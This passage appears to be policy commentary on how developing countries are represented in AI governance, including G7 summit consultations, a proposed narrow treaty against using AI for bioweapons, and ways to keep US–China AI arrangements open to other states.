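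Inviting developing countries to small-group summits does not settle the question of their representation. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions at the 2026 G7 summit. But the commitments described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* aimed at a common framework "among advanced economies", so Kenya was consulted on rules meant mainly for other countries.

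Amodei suggested limiting what an agreement covers instead of which countries join, and choosing measures every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. All states could then take part, and such a ban might be quick to negotiate because a treaty already bans the weapons themselves. This approach would leave harder questions, such as when a company may release a model, to the company and its government.

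Governments could also use the common understandings to ask the small groups to keep others informed and involved. The American–Chinese incident channel could be asked to pass urgent warnings to other countries, and any agreement on testing could be kept open to new members. Neither power would have to give up control of its own developers, so these requests are more likely to be adopted by consensus than a demand for inspections. They would also fit the State Department's interest in coordinating on "real-world harms", although Kratsios might see even a duty to warn as a drift towards global governance.
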